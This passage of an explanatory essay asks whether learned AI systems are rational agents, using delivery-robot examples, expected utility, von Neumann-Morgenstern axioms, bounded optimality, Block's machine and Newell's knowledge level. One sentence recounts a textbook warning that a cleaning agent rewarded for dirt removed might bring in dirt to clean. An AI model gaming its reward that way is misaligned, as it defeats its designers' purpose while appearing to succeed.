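# Whether machine-learning systems are rational agents, and whether they should be called AI

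## Programs that reason from rules and programs that learn from data

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of research that tries to build machines with abilities people regard as intelligent in humans and other animals, such as proving theorems, playing chess, recognising faces and holding a conversation. Researchers have taken two broad approaches. In the first, programmers write down what a machine needs to know and the rules by which it should draw conclusions. In the second, machine learning, they write a procedure that adjusts the machine in response to examples or feedback, and its behaviour results from those adjustments. The first approach dominated research from the mid-1950s to the mid-1990s. The second has produced most of the celebrated systems since about 2012, including the language models behind today's chatbots.

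The success of machine learning has left two disputes open. The first is whether the concepts of rationality apply to programs that learn from data. People use these concepts to explain one another's conduct. They might say that a courier believed the bridge was closed, preferred to arrive on time, inferred that the tunnel was quicker and chose it. The concepts seem to fit a program that works from written rules, because people can read its premises and conclusions. It is much less clear that they fit a program made of numbers fitted to data. The second dispute is whether such programs should be called "AI". Some people doubt that they should, and some hold that research on the safety of these systems should distinguish machine learning from the wider aim of building intelligent machines.

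### Explicit reasoners

An explicit reasoner is a program that derives its outputs by applying written rules, or a search procedure, to symbols that people can read. A symbol is a token with a fixed meaning, such as "open" in the statement "door 12 is open". A rule permits a step from some statements to another. For example, if a door is open and the robot stands in front of it, the robot can enter the room behind it. Search means trying sequences of steps in a systematic order. For example, the program can list every position one step away from the current one, then every position one step beyond those, until it reaches the goal or runs out of time. The techniques for building such programs are called symbolic methods, and they include logic, search, planning and production rules ("if this, then do that").

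An early example is the Logic Theorist, a program that proved elementary theorems of logic, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon showed at the 1956 Dartmouth conference. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, used about 450 rules to diagnose blood infections and did as well as some specialists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* describes the general scheme for a machine of this type that acts in the world. The designer supplies initial statements about the surroundings. The machine adds new statements from its sensors, works out what follows from all of them, acts, and repeats the process. New information can cancel an earlier conclusion. Given that Tweety is a bird and that birds fly, a program may conclude that Tweety flies, but it has to drop that conclusion when it receives the statement that Tweety is a penguin. In classical deductive logic, an added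 premise never cancels a conclusion, so researchers devised other logics in which it can.

A person can trace the work of a rule-based program line by line and find the rule that caused an error. The program can still make mistakes, and it may not consider every possibility. An algorithm for unbeatable chess is easy to state (examine every possible continuation to the end of the game), but no computer could finish running it, so real chess programs cut the search short.

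### Learned systems

Most learned systems today are neural networks. A network consists of simple units joined by links, and each link has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each value it receives by the weight of the link, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function. In the simplest case, the unit outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 if it does not. A network that reads handwritten digits, for instance, might take in the brightness of each point in a photograph and output scores for the digits 0 to 9. The weights are the network's parameters and determine what it does, but they have no labels, and a person who reads them one by one learns almost nothing.

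A learning algorithm sets these numbers. It typically starts from random weights. It then runs the network on an example, measures how far the output was from the desired one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, repeating these steps often millions of times. The algorithm is a fairly short program that people wrote and can read, and in most applications it stops running when training ends. People then use the learned system, which is the network with its final weights. It is easy to confuse statements about the algorithm with statements about the learned system. Programmers built the algorithm to search for weights that reduce error, but this doesn't imply that the network it produces searches for anything.

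In supervised learning, a program learns from example inputs paired with the correct outputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates it with the inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the outputs 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. The aim is to learn a function that matches the true one, here the square of the number, on new inputs as well as on these five. Fitting the examples does not guarantee this. The formula n² + (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4)(n−5) also fits all five pairs, but it gives 156 instead of 36 for the input 6. In practice, programs learn from far more examples. A standard collection for recognising handwritten digits contains 60,000 labelled images.

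In reinforcement learning, the machine acts over time and occasionally receives a reward or penalty for the results, but nobody supplies the correct output. A chess program may get its only feedback at the end of the game. The learning algorithm then has to make some of the earlier moves more likely and others less likely, although nobody has marked which ones were good.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next, and the right answer is whatever came next in the original text. Developers usually train the model further, with sample answers and reinforcement learning, so that it follows instructions or completes tasks. Improvements increasingly come from this later stage, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news article on the international scientific assessment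 of the same name.

### Two robots at a fork

Suppose a delivery robot has to take a parcel across a building. Route A always takes 30 minutes. Route B goes through a door that is open with probability 0.8, in which case the trip takes 20 minutes. If the door is locked, the robot has to turn back and the trip takes 60 minutes.

A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely an outcome is. A utility is a number that expresses how good the outcome is, by the standard used to make the choice. The expected utility of a choice is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. If only time matters, and every minute matters equally, the utility of a trip can be its length in minutes with a minus sign. Route B takes 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 28 minutes on average, so its expected utility is −28. Route A's is −30, so B is the better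 choice.

Utility need not fall steadily as travel time increases. If the parcel is a hot lunch that is worthless after 45 minutes, the 20-minute trip might be worth 100, the 30-minute trip 90 and the 60-minute trip 0. Route A now scores 90 and route B scores 80, so the robot should take A, although B is still faster on average.

In the section *One-Off Decisions* of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, David Poole and Alan Mackworth give a richer example and show where such numbers can come from. A robot can take a short route, where it falls down the stairs with probability 0.2, or a long route, where the probability is 0.01. It can also wear pads, which are heavy but soften a fall. The best outcome has a utility of 100 and the worst has 0. Every other outcome is compared with a gamble between those two. For example, falling on the short route with pads on has a utility of 35 if it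 is exactly as good as a 35 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 65 per cent chance of the worst. The expected utility is 83 for the short route with pads, 80.6 for the short route without them, 79.2 for the long route without pads and 74.55 for the long route with them. The best plan is therefore to wear pads and take the short route, even though the robot is twenty times as likely to fall there as on the long route.

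Now put two different robots at the fork between A and B. The first contains a planner, an explicit reasoner that holds the routes, times and probabilities in readable form. It computes 30 for A and 28 for B, compares them and picks B. The second contains a network that a reinforcement-learning algorithm has trained. During training this robot made thousands of deliveries, each minute on the way reduced its reward, and the algorithm adjusted the weights so that choices followed by higher rewards became more likely. Route B did better on average. The network now gives B a higher score than A whenever the robot reaches the fork. It picks B because similar choices brought reward, and the probability 0.8 need not appear anywhere inside it. (Some methods train a network to estimate the reward itself. A figure close to −28 then does appear, but it comes from fitted weights and need not come from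 a sum over the two possible trips.)

Somebody watching from the corridor would see the same behaviour from both robots, but its causes differ, and the difference shows when the facts change. Route B is faster on average only while the door is open more than three times in four. If the caretaker starts locking it more often, and a technician corrects the planner's probability from 0.8 to 0.7, the average for B rises to 32 minutes and the first robot takes route A on its next trip. The second robot has no such entry to correct. It will keep taking B until further training changes its weights, unless its sensors detect a sign of the change that its training happened to cover.

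### Systems that combine the two

Many real systems combine the two approaches. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five in March 2016, used a search procedure and two neural networks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the search samples sequences of legal moves because there are too many to examine them all, while one network helps to evaluate positions and the other helps to model how expert opponents play. Similarly, a language model can turn a question into formal statements and call a theorem prover, an explicit reasoner, to look for a derivation in which every step obeys the rules of logic.

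A system can also combine the two approaches at different stages. The encyclopedia also reports a method, described by Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling in 1986, that uses logic to design a simple control mechanism for a robot. The finished mechanism reacts quickly and contains no logic in the usual sense, because all the inference took place beforehand. Conversely, some learning algorithms produce readable rules or decision trees, so a program can learn from data and then reason explicitly. Language models have made the distinction less clear. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, so-called reasoning models produce several candidate results and compare them before settling on an answer. The intermediate text is often readable, but fitted weights generate every word of it. The question of whether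 a mixed system reasons is therefore incomplete until one specifies whether it concerns the network, the prover or the two working together.

### Why the two disputes run together

The first dispute is about whether the second robot believes that B is quicker, prefers to arrive early, or draws any inference when it turns towards the door. The answer depends on what these concepts require and on what goes on inside the machine. The second is about what people should call systems of this kind and how they should divide up research on them. The history of the word "AI" and the practical effects of using it broadly or narrowly both matter here.

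People conflate the question of whether machine-learning systems are rational agents with the question of whether they are AI, largely because of how the field defines itself. In *What Is AI?*, the opening section of the fourth edition of the standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (2020) define a rational agent as one that acts to achieve the best outcome or, under uncertainty, the best expected outcome. They write that AI has concentrated on studying and building "agents that do the right thing". Poole and Mackworth likewise define AI as the study of intelligent computational agents. These definitions make a short argument look compelling: AI is the study and construction of rational agents; a trained network is not rational, since it only repeats what brought reward; so a trained network is not AI. Anyone who wants to call a trained network AI then seems obliged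 to defend its rationality as well.

The preface to the second edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* describes an agent as something that maps what it perceives to what it does, and lists neural networks beside production systems and planners as ways to implement the mapping. The fourth edition adds that correct inference is only one of several mechanisms for achieving rationality. Pulling a hand back from a hot stove, for example, involves no inference, and it usually works better than a slower action taken after careful thought. So a critic who calls a neural network irrational because it does not reason is using the word in a different sense from Russell and Norvig's. They also concede that no machine can always take the best action in a complex environment, because the computation would be too heavy. If a system had to be perfectly rational to count as rational, no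 chess program would qualify either.

One can consistently call the second robot AI and deny that it is rational. Russell and Norvig list four aims that researchers have pursued under the name of AI, and two of them measure success by similarity to humans. In Alan Turing's 1950 test, an interrogator tries to tell a machine's written answers from a person's. A language model that reproduced human conversation, including all the usual human mistakes, would do very well on it. Newell and Simon wanted the steps of their General Problem Solver to match those of human subjects in order and timing, which is different from solving problems in the best way. A reader can accept machine learning as a subfield of AI, as Russell and Norvig do, and still hold that the robot at the fork has no beliefs or preferences. Others would dispute that second claim. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, Poole and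 Mackworth treat it as arguable that acting intelligently is the same as being intelligent. On that view, the two robots are either both intelligent or both unintelligent, since they act alike.

A person can also consistently call a machine rational but not AI. Russell and Norvig point out that several other disciplines use the same model of rational choice. In control theory a controller minimises a cost, in statistics a decision rule minimises a loss, and in economics a decision maker maximises utility. An engineer who tuned a controller to minimise average delivery time would produce a third robot that takes route B. She could grant that its choice is rational, in the sense of having the best expected outcome, and still classify the machine as control theory.

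## Three things meant by calling a system rational

An engineer who calls her controller's choice rational means that it has the best expected outcome (rationality as success). An economist might mean that the choice fits the controller's other choices (rationality as consistency), and a philosopher might mean that the controller reached it by responding to reasons (rationality as reasoning). AI researchers have borrowed from all three. The survey *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) found no unified definition of a rational agent in the field and traced the competing definitions largely to economics, philosophy and psychology.

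### Rationality as consistency

Both beliefs and choices can be inconsistent. *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning* (Doyle, 1992) distinguishes a logical sense of rationality from an economic one. Someone who asserts a statement and its negation, or who accepts "p" and "if p then q" but refuses to accept "q", is irrational in the logical sense. The economic sense concerns preferences among alternatives, and economists and decision theorists usually define it with axioms.

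The best-known axioms go back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They concern preferences among lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Route B in the delivery example is a lottery over two trip lengths, while route A is a lottery with a single outcome. In the usual notation, X ≽ Y means that the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and X ∼ Y means that it is indifferent between them. The expression pX + (1 − p)Z stands for the lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. The axioms cover all lotteries X, Y and Z:

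- Completeness: X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. The agent can compare any two options, though it may be indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. Preferences never run in a circle.
- Continuity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then pX + (1 − p)Z ∼ Y for some probability p. Some gamble between the best and the worst option is exactly as good as the one in the middle.
- Independence: for every p above 0 and up to 1, X ≽ Y if and only if pX + (1 − p)Z ≽ pY + (1 − p)Z. Mixing the same third option into both lotteries leaves their order unchanged.

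A robot violates completeness if it can neither rank a quick, noisy trip against a slow, quiet one nor treat them as equally good. It violates transitivity if it prefers the stairs to the lift, the lift to the ramp and the ramp to the stairs. A robot that would accept any delay to avoid even the smallest chance of injuring someone violates continuity, because no gamble between a fast trip and an injury is exactly as good as a slow trip. Poole and Mackworth relied on continuity when they valued a padded fall by comparing it with a gamble.

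People often violate independence. In an example that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, many people prefer a guaranteed one million to a lottery with an 89 per cent chance of one million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. Yet the only difference between the two pairs is that an 89 per cent chance of one million, which both options in the first pair include, is replaced by an 89 per cent chance of nothing in the second.

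Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a utility function u, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that the agent finds X at least as good as Y if and only if X's expected utility is at least as high as Y's. In symbols, X ≽ Y if and only if Σ P(s | X)u(s) ≥ Σ P(s | Y)u(s), where s runs over the outcomes and P(s | X) is the probability of s under X. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) used the four axioms to test language models.

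The function u is unique except for its unit and its zero point. Doyle notes that au + b produces the same choices as u for any positive a and any b, so the delivery robot chooses the same route whether it counts minutes or seconds. But a ranking of the outcomes is not enough to determine the best choice. The three trip lengths rank in the same order for the ordinary parcel and the hot lunch, yet the best route is B for the parcel and A for the lunch.

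Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not prove that anyone ought to obey the axioms. Someone who knowingly violates independence by making Allais's choices can reply that certainty matters to them and that the axiom is too strict. The theorem also does not restrict what an agent wants. A delivery robot that always prefers the longer trip, and ranks lotteries by their expected length, would deliver every parcel late and still satisfy all four axioms.

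The theorem also does not specify how the agent arrives at its choices. On Doyle's account, a choice is rational if it is the most preferred one, even if a fixed rule produced it. He calls such choices "implicitly rational" and reserves "explicitly rational" for those that result from calculating and comparing the alternatives. He says AI designers normally look for implicitly rational procedures because they expect them to need less computation. Consistent behaviour is therefore not enough to establish that a machine contains a utility function or multiplies anything by a probability.

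Testing a machine against the axioms is also difficult because they cover preferences among all lotteries, while an observer sees only some choices and has to decide which outcomes count as the same. For example, the robot's choices between stairs, lift and ramp are no longer circular if "the stairs when the lift was available" and "the stairs when the ramp was available" count as different outcomes. With enough freedom to redescribe outcomes, an observer can find a utility function for almost any behaviour, including that of a stone, so the test is informative only if the observer fixes the descriptions first.

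### Rationality as success

A rational agent, in Russell and Norvig's sense, responds to each sequence of percepts (the inputs from its sensors) with the action that is expected to maximise its performance measure, given those percepts and whatever knowledge it started with. The performance measure is a score for what happens in the world, and the designer usually sets it. In the first edition of their textbook (1995), Russell and Norvig warn that a cleaning agent rewarded for the amount of dirt it cleans up might bring in a load of dirt each morning to remove it. They also describe a man who crosses an empty street and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner. His decision to cross was rational because the standard is expected success given what the agent has perceived.

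Even this standard is out of reach in complex environments, because computation takes time. Russell's "Rationality and Intelligence" (1997) distinguishes four notions that deal with the problem in different ways. He had already given most of the formal detail two years earlier with Devika Subramanian. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, describe them as follows:

- A perfectly rational agent maximises its expected utility at every instant, given the information it has acquired.
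- A calculatively rational agent eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it began deliberating. A chess program of this type finds the right move, but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.
- An agent with metalevel rationality finds the best combination of computation and action for each decision. But deciding what to compute also takes time, and it is often harder than the original problem.
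- A bounded-optimal agent behaves as well as possible given its computational resources.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's version of the list has bounded rationality in place of metalevel rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Herbert Simon coined the term "bounded rationality" when he argued that economists should replace perfect rationality with a conception suited to agents with limited information and computing capacity. His agents satisfice, meaning that they stop at the first option that reaches a preset level of satisfaction. A satisficer may stop well short of the best its resources allow, which a bounded-optimal agent by definition achieves.

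Russell and Subramanian define the bounded-optimal program as

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all l in L_M.

M is the architecture, the machine that runs the program, with its particular speed and memory. L_M is the set of all programs l that M can run. **E** is the set of environments in which the machine might have to work, with a probability for each. V(l, M, **E**) is the expected utility of running l on M, where a function U gives the utility of the history of the world that results in each environment. "Argmax" means the argument that gives the highest value, so l_opt is the program with the highest V, or any one of them if several tie.

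Perfect rationality has almost the same formula, f_opt = argmax V(f, **E**), but f ranges over every possible mapping from percept histories to actions, including mappings that no program could carry out in time. Bounded optimality considers only programs the machine can run, so some program is certain to meet its standard. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory holds 67,108,864 bits, so it can store at most 2 to the power of 67,108,864 different programs. Because that number is finite, one program or a small class of equally good ones has to do better than all the others, as Russell (2017) explains in *Defining Intelligence*. This argument doesn't show how to find the best program, and Russell and Subramanian joked that they were not yet ready to announce the best chess program for an 8-megabyte computer.

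They could solve smaller problems, such as a program made up of rules that each take a known time and produce an answer of known quality. In one example, three rules take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A deadline arrives at a random moment within 10 seconds, all moments being equally likely, and the machine uses the best answer it has by then. The 7-second rule finishes in time with probability 0.3, so running it alone is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The 5-second rule finishes in time with probability 0.5, so running it alone is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is more even though its answer is worse. Running all three in order of length is also worth 0.25.

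Russell and Subramanian treat each rule as a black box, so its inner workings don't affect the calculation, and they suggest that it could be a neural network. Their utility function is also external to the agent, which may or may not represent it internally. They are concerned first with what an agent does, "not necessarily what it thinks, or even whether it thinks at all". A trained network could therefore be the bounded-optimal program for its machine even if it contains no readable premises.

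### Rationality as reasoning

Many philosophers and psychologists would object that this leaves out what they want to assess, which is how a conclusion was reached. Imagine two jurors who vote to convict a guilty defendant. One has weighed the evidence and the other has tossed a coin. Both votes are correct, but only the first juror reached the verdict rationally. Having good evidence is not enough either. A detective may know that the butler's fingerprints are on the safe but suspect him only out of dislike. The evidence supports the detective's conclusion, but it isn't why he believes it.

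In this sense, rationality is a property of how an agent reaches a belief or a choice. Blaisdell (2018), in *Rationality*, an encyclopedia entry on animal cognition, defines being rational as reasoning on the basis of logic. He adds that the definition is neutral about physical mechanism, so it can apply to computing machines as well as organisms. A critic who accepts this definition therefore can't deny that learned systems are rational just because they are machines. Some philosophers set a broader standard than logic, because reasoning well can also mean weighing evidence, as a juror does. They ask whether the agent responds to its reasons in the right way, and disagree about whether that requires explicit inference.

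Research on animals makes the three standards easier to compare, because researchers cannot ask animals what they were thinking. Bateson (2010), reviewing work on animal choice, notes that researchers use "rationality" for both the mechanism of choice and its outcome. The behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik drew finer distinctions in "Meanings of Rationality" (2006). He defines economic rationality as choosing consistently, so that the choices maximise some utility function. Biological rationality is behaving in ways that maximise inclusive fitness in the circumstances in which the species evolved. Inclusive fitness counts an animal's effect on its relatives' reproduction as well as its own. Philosophical-psychological rationality is arriving at beliefs or actions by reasoning.

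Kacelnik's economic rationality is rationality as consistency, and his philosophical-psychological rationality is rationality as reasoning. His biological rationality is a special case of rationality as success, with inclusive fitness as the performance measure. The analogy between animals and machines weakens here, because natural selection gives biologists a standard reason to choose fitness as the measure, while a learned system has several candidates. These include the reward used in training, the designer's purpose and the user's purpose, and they can conflict.

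Inconsistent choices can also be successful, as Berg and Gigerenzer (2006) point out in *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, a comment on work by Kacelnik, Cynthia Schuck-Paim and Lorena Pompilio. Some animals try an option that currently yields less food, which lets them notice when conditions change. Their choices look intransitive, but the habit is biologically adaptive. Similarly, reinforcement-learning programs take random actions during training to find out whether another action yields more reward.

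### Six hard cases

The standards are easiest to tell apart in cases where they conflict. One is a thermostat that turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above it. Another is a bird that usually feeds at the richer of two patches but occasionally visits the poorer one. A third is a theorem prover with the axioms that all mammals bear live young and that the platypus is a mammal. It correctly derives that the platypus bears live young, which is false because the platypus lays eggs.

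The philosopher Ned Block described a stranger machine in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981). Its programmers would list and store every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After the judge answers, it looks for one that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine would give sensible replies for an hour, but Block maintained that it would be no more intelligent than a toaster. He used it to argue that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

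| Case | Consistency | Success | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, trivially. A preference for 20 degrees fits everything it does, and it has too few options to violate an axiom. | Yes, if only the room temperature counts. No, if fuel counts too and it heats an empty house. | No. The temperature moves a switch, and nothing in the device serves as a premise. |
| Block's machine | It depends on the list. One stored conversation may express a liking for tea and another a dislike of it. | Yes, for an hour of conversation. No after that, when the list runs out. | No, on Block's view. The programmers did the thinking. |
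| Foraging bird | No, if only food counts, since it sometimes picks the poorer patch. Yes, if information counts as part of the outcome. | Yes, if the patches change often enough to repay the visits. | Disputed. The answer depends on whether having reasons requires concepts. |
| Theorem prover with a false axiom | Yes for its beliefs, if its axioms do not contradict one another. It has no preferences to test. | Yes, if valid proofs count. No, if only true conclusions count. | Yes, since each step follows from earlier ones. A stricter standard would also require it to question its axioms. |
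| Delivery robot with a planner | Yes. It ranks routes by expected minutes, and such a ranking satisfies all four axioms. | Yes, on the information it has. No, if it keeps finding the door locked and still uses 0.8. | Yes. It derives its choice from stored statements about the routes. |
| Delivery robot with a trained network | Yes at the fork. Unknown elsewhere, since training on deliveries does not guarantee consistent choices among other options. | Yes, while the door is open more than three times in four. No, if it keeps finding the door locked more often and still takes B. | Disputed. The answer depends on what happens in the network and on whether reasoning must be explicit. |

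The verdicts vary within every column, and only the thermostat and the planner come close to a simple yes on consistency. The thermostat's result matters little because it would be hard to build a thermostat that failed. The prover reasons well but reaches a false conclusion, while Block's machine replies well without reasoning at all.

Critics sometimes liken language models to Block's machine. The comparison is a useful warning that good answers do not prove reasoning, but it cannot be exact, because no physical memory could hold every sensible hour-long conversation. A language model must therefore produce many of its replies without looking them up. The same memory limit excludes Block's program from L_M for every real machine, so it cannot be bounded-optimal for any computer people could build. This does not settle whether a language model's actual method deserves to be called reasoning.

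The bird's last cell is disputed for a different reason. In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley argues that animals can have reasons for action that work only in a particular context, even if they lack full conceptual abilities and can't apply an inference to any subject they can think about. She calls these "islands of practical rationality". A philosopher who regards those abilities as essential will deny that the bird has reasons, however well it feeds itself.

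### The disagreement that remains

People who argue about learned systems often have different columns of the table in mind. The engineer says that the trained robot is rational because it takes the faster route on average. The philosopher says that it isn't, because it has never considered the door. The economist wants to see it choose among other routes before deciding. All three can be right because they mean different things by "rational", and so they would need different evidence to change their minds. The engineer would ask for delivery records, the economist for more choices, and the philosopher for an account of what happens inside the network.

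Similarly, one person may point to a language model's contradictory answers and another to the many tasks it has completed, without either refuting the other. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi argue that language models seem irrational because people evaluate them by measures that differ from their training goals. A model trained to predict text may achieve that goal by reproducing a common human error, but fail a user who wanted the right answer. Doyle had earlier warned against confusing an artificial agent's preferences with its utility to its designer, its user or a bystander.

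Once people agree on which sense of "rational" they mean, much of their disagreement can be addressed by testing. To test for consistency, they have to agree on which outcomes count as the same and then observe enough choices. To test for success, they need to agree on a measure, a range of environments and the machine's resources. They may argue bitterly about the measure, since it reflects what they care about, but once they agree on these terms, the question has an answer, even if nobody can calculate it.

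Disagreements about rationality as reasoning are harder to settle. Two people could agree on every weight in the trained network and every choice the robot will ever make, and still disagree about whether it has a reason for taking route B. One holds that reasoning requires premises in a form that the system can use to draw conclusions, and finds no such premise about the door. The other holds that an internal state functions as a belief if it makes the robot favour B and would change if further training showed the door to be locked more often. The sceptic might concede if a technician found a quantity inside the network that tracked the door's chance of being open and altered the choice accordingly. But she might also reply that such a quantity only causes the robot's behaviour, as the bending metal strip does in an old thermostat.

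Hurley's conditions for animals suggest a position between the two. She requires that a reason work together with the agent's other reasons and aims, which is roughly what she means by holism, and that the agent be able to make mistakes. Only then is the reason the agent's own. The trained robot that keeps walking into a locked door is making a mistake by the engineer's measure, but the sceptic and her opponent still dispute whether it is making one by any standard of its own.

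## Whether a learning program's behaviour follows from what it knows

One way to avoid the argument about what happens inside the trained robot is to ask how well an observer could predict its route from what it is trying to achieve and what it knows about the building. People routinely predict one another this way. Allen Newell thought engineers could describe computers in the same way, and he made this the subject of the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Six years later the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich applied the idea to programs that learn, and found that it failed for those that generalise from examples.

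### The knowledge level

Engineers describe a computer at several levels: currents and voltages at the circuit level, bits at the logic level, and programs and data structures at the symbol level. Each description leaves out the details of the levels below, so a programmer doesn't need to know electronics. In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1980) proposed another level directly above the symbol level. At this level, an agent has a body that can perform certain actions, a set of goals, and knowledge. A single law, the principle of rationality, connects them: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action.

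Newell defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that its behaviour follows from the principle of rationality. The observer works out what the agent would have to know and want for its actions to make sense, then uses that to predict what it will do next. Newell denied that knowledge is a data structure. Any number of facts about a chess position might bear on a player's next move, so no finite list could hold them all, and a stored list does nothing without processes that use it.

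*Learning at the Knowledge Level* (Dietterich, 1986) illustrates the method with a monkey in a room with a chair and a bunch of bananas that hangs out of reach. The monkey wants to eat bananas. It knows that it can push the chair, climb on it, grasp bananas and eat them, and that it could reach the bananas from the chair. It therefore knows a plan that would work: push the chair under the bananas, climb up, grasp and eat. By the principle of rationality, this plan is one of the things the monkey might do. The prediction is weak, because another plan might also work. It also depends on the premises. A monkey that dislikes bananas may leave the chair alone, unless it wants to please a friend who likes them.

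The prediction does not depend on how the monkey arrives at its behaviour. Dietterich pointed out that the monkey might perform the whole sequence out of fixed habit, with nothing inside it corresponding to the premises. Newell's concept of rationality therefore differs from rationality as reasoning. Newell added in a footnote that he was not trying to settle whether a rational agent must be able to give its reasons.

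Inferring the plan from the separate facts assumes that an agent knows everything that follows logically from what it knows. Anyone who had learned the rules of chess would then know how to play perfectly. Newell accepted this and called his level a radical approximation. It works well for predicting that a person who knows arithmetic can add a column of figures, but badly for predicting whether someone will remember a telephone number they have just looked up.

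An agent's knowledge and goals are sometimes not enough to predict what it will do. In Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", a princess has to signal to her lover which of two doors to open. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a beautiful rival whom he would marry. Everything the princess knows and wants does not determine which door she picks. Newell recognised that decision theorists could settle the matter by giving her a complete set of preferences, but he objected that such a set specifies her choices directly instead of explaining them by what she knows. The same objection applies to an observer who finds a utility function for a stone.

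Newell held that the knowledge level is as real as the circuits. By contrast, he read the philosopher Daniel Dennett's similar "intentional stance" as a point of view that an observer adopts. He postponed discussing learning.

### Programs that get faster and programs that leap

Dietterich used two properties to sort learning programs into three classes. A program is deductively describable if an observer can predict its behaviour by logical deduction from statements that do not mention its internal symbols. It shows knowledge-level learning if the knowledge the observer must ascribe to it grows over time, meaning that the later knowledge settles every question the earlier knowledge settled and at least one more.

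LEX, a program that solves integration problems in calculus, is an example of symbol-level learning. It starts with the standard operations, such as integration by parts, and could solve any solvable problem by trying them in sequence for long enough. With practice it learns which operation to try first, so it gets faster. But a knowledge-level description leaves out speed, so by that description LEX knows as much before practice as after it.

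MRS is a database that draws deductions. If a user enters that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man, the program can answer that Socrates is mortal, but it can't answer whether Homer is. Once the user adds that Homer is a man, it answers that he is mortal too. This is deductive knowledge-level learning, because the program's knowledge has grown and every answer follows from what the user has entered.

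The difficulty arises with programs that derive general rules from examples. Dietterich classed this as nondeductive knowledge-level learning. One such program, AQ11, used 290 diseased plants to produce rules for diagnosing 15 soybean diseases. In a smaller illustration, it receives three objects: a small red square that is pretty, a big black circle that is pretty, and a small black circle that is not. It may conclude that all big or red things are pretty. The examples don't imply this, since "all big or square things are pretty" fits them just as well. An observer who knows the examples and AQ11's goal of printing true statements cannot tell which rule it will print.

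The observer could still make the prediction by assuming that AQ11 already knew something, for instance that either everything big or red is pretty, or everything big or black is. The third object rules out the second possibility, so the first follows. For the soybeans, however, the observer would have to assume that AQ11 knew something about soybeans before it saw any, and make a new assumption for every new subject, which Dietterich called absurd.

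Dietterich's classes depend on where the observer draws the boundary of the system. LEX as a whole gains no knowledge, but the part that stores advice about which operation to try gains some by generalising from solved problems. Likewise, a chess grandmaster learns nothing in years of study if knowing the rules already counts as knowing perfect play. Dietterich found that result unsatisfying, and he divided the grandmaster into a part that knows the rules and a growing store of familiar positions. He also imagined a program that generates random strings and keeps any that form a sentence consistent with what it already holds. By his definition the program's knowledge grows, though nobody would call its method rational.

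Dietterich's later chapter, *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, made the idealisation explicit. To find out what a program knows, an observer considers how it would behave with unlimited computing resources. Even then, the observer cannot predict the behaviour of ID3, a program that learns to classify objects, from the knowledge ascribed to it. After one example, a small red square labelled pretty, ID3 classifies everything as pretty. After a second, a large black square labelled ugly, it classifies all black things as ugly, including a large black circle that it would have classified as pretty after the first example. The second example contradicts the knowledge that the observer had ascribed to ID3, and the principle of rationality cannot be used to predict how an agent with contradictory knowledge will behave.

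### Sixteen rules that fit the same examples

Suppose the delivery robot has to predict whether a door is locked from three yes/no features: whether it is after six o'clock, whether the hall light is on, and whether the cleaner's trolley is outside. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, 101 means after six, light off, trolley outside. The three features give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cases. A rule labels each case open or locked, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

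The robot has seen four cases. The door was open at 000 and 011, and locked at 101 and 110. These examples fix half of each rule and leave 2⁴ = 16 rules that fit. For any case the robot has not seen, eight of the sixteen rules give "locked" and eight give "open". Here are two of the sixteen:

| Case | What the robot saw | Rule: locked after six | Rule: locked when light and trolley differ |
|---|---|---|---|
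| 000 | open | open | open |
| 011 | open | open | open |
| 101 | locked | locked | locked |
| 110 | locked | locked | locked |
| 001 | not seen | open | locked |
| 010 | not seen | open | locked |
| 100 | not seen | locked | open |
| 111 | not seen | locked | open |

The two rules agree on every case the robot has seen and disagree on all the others. Guessing more cleverly doesn't help, because any set of four predictions gets exactly two right on average across the sixteen rules.

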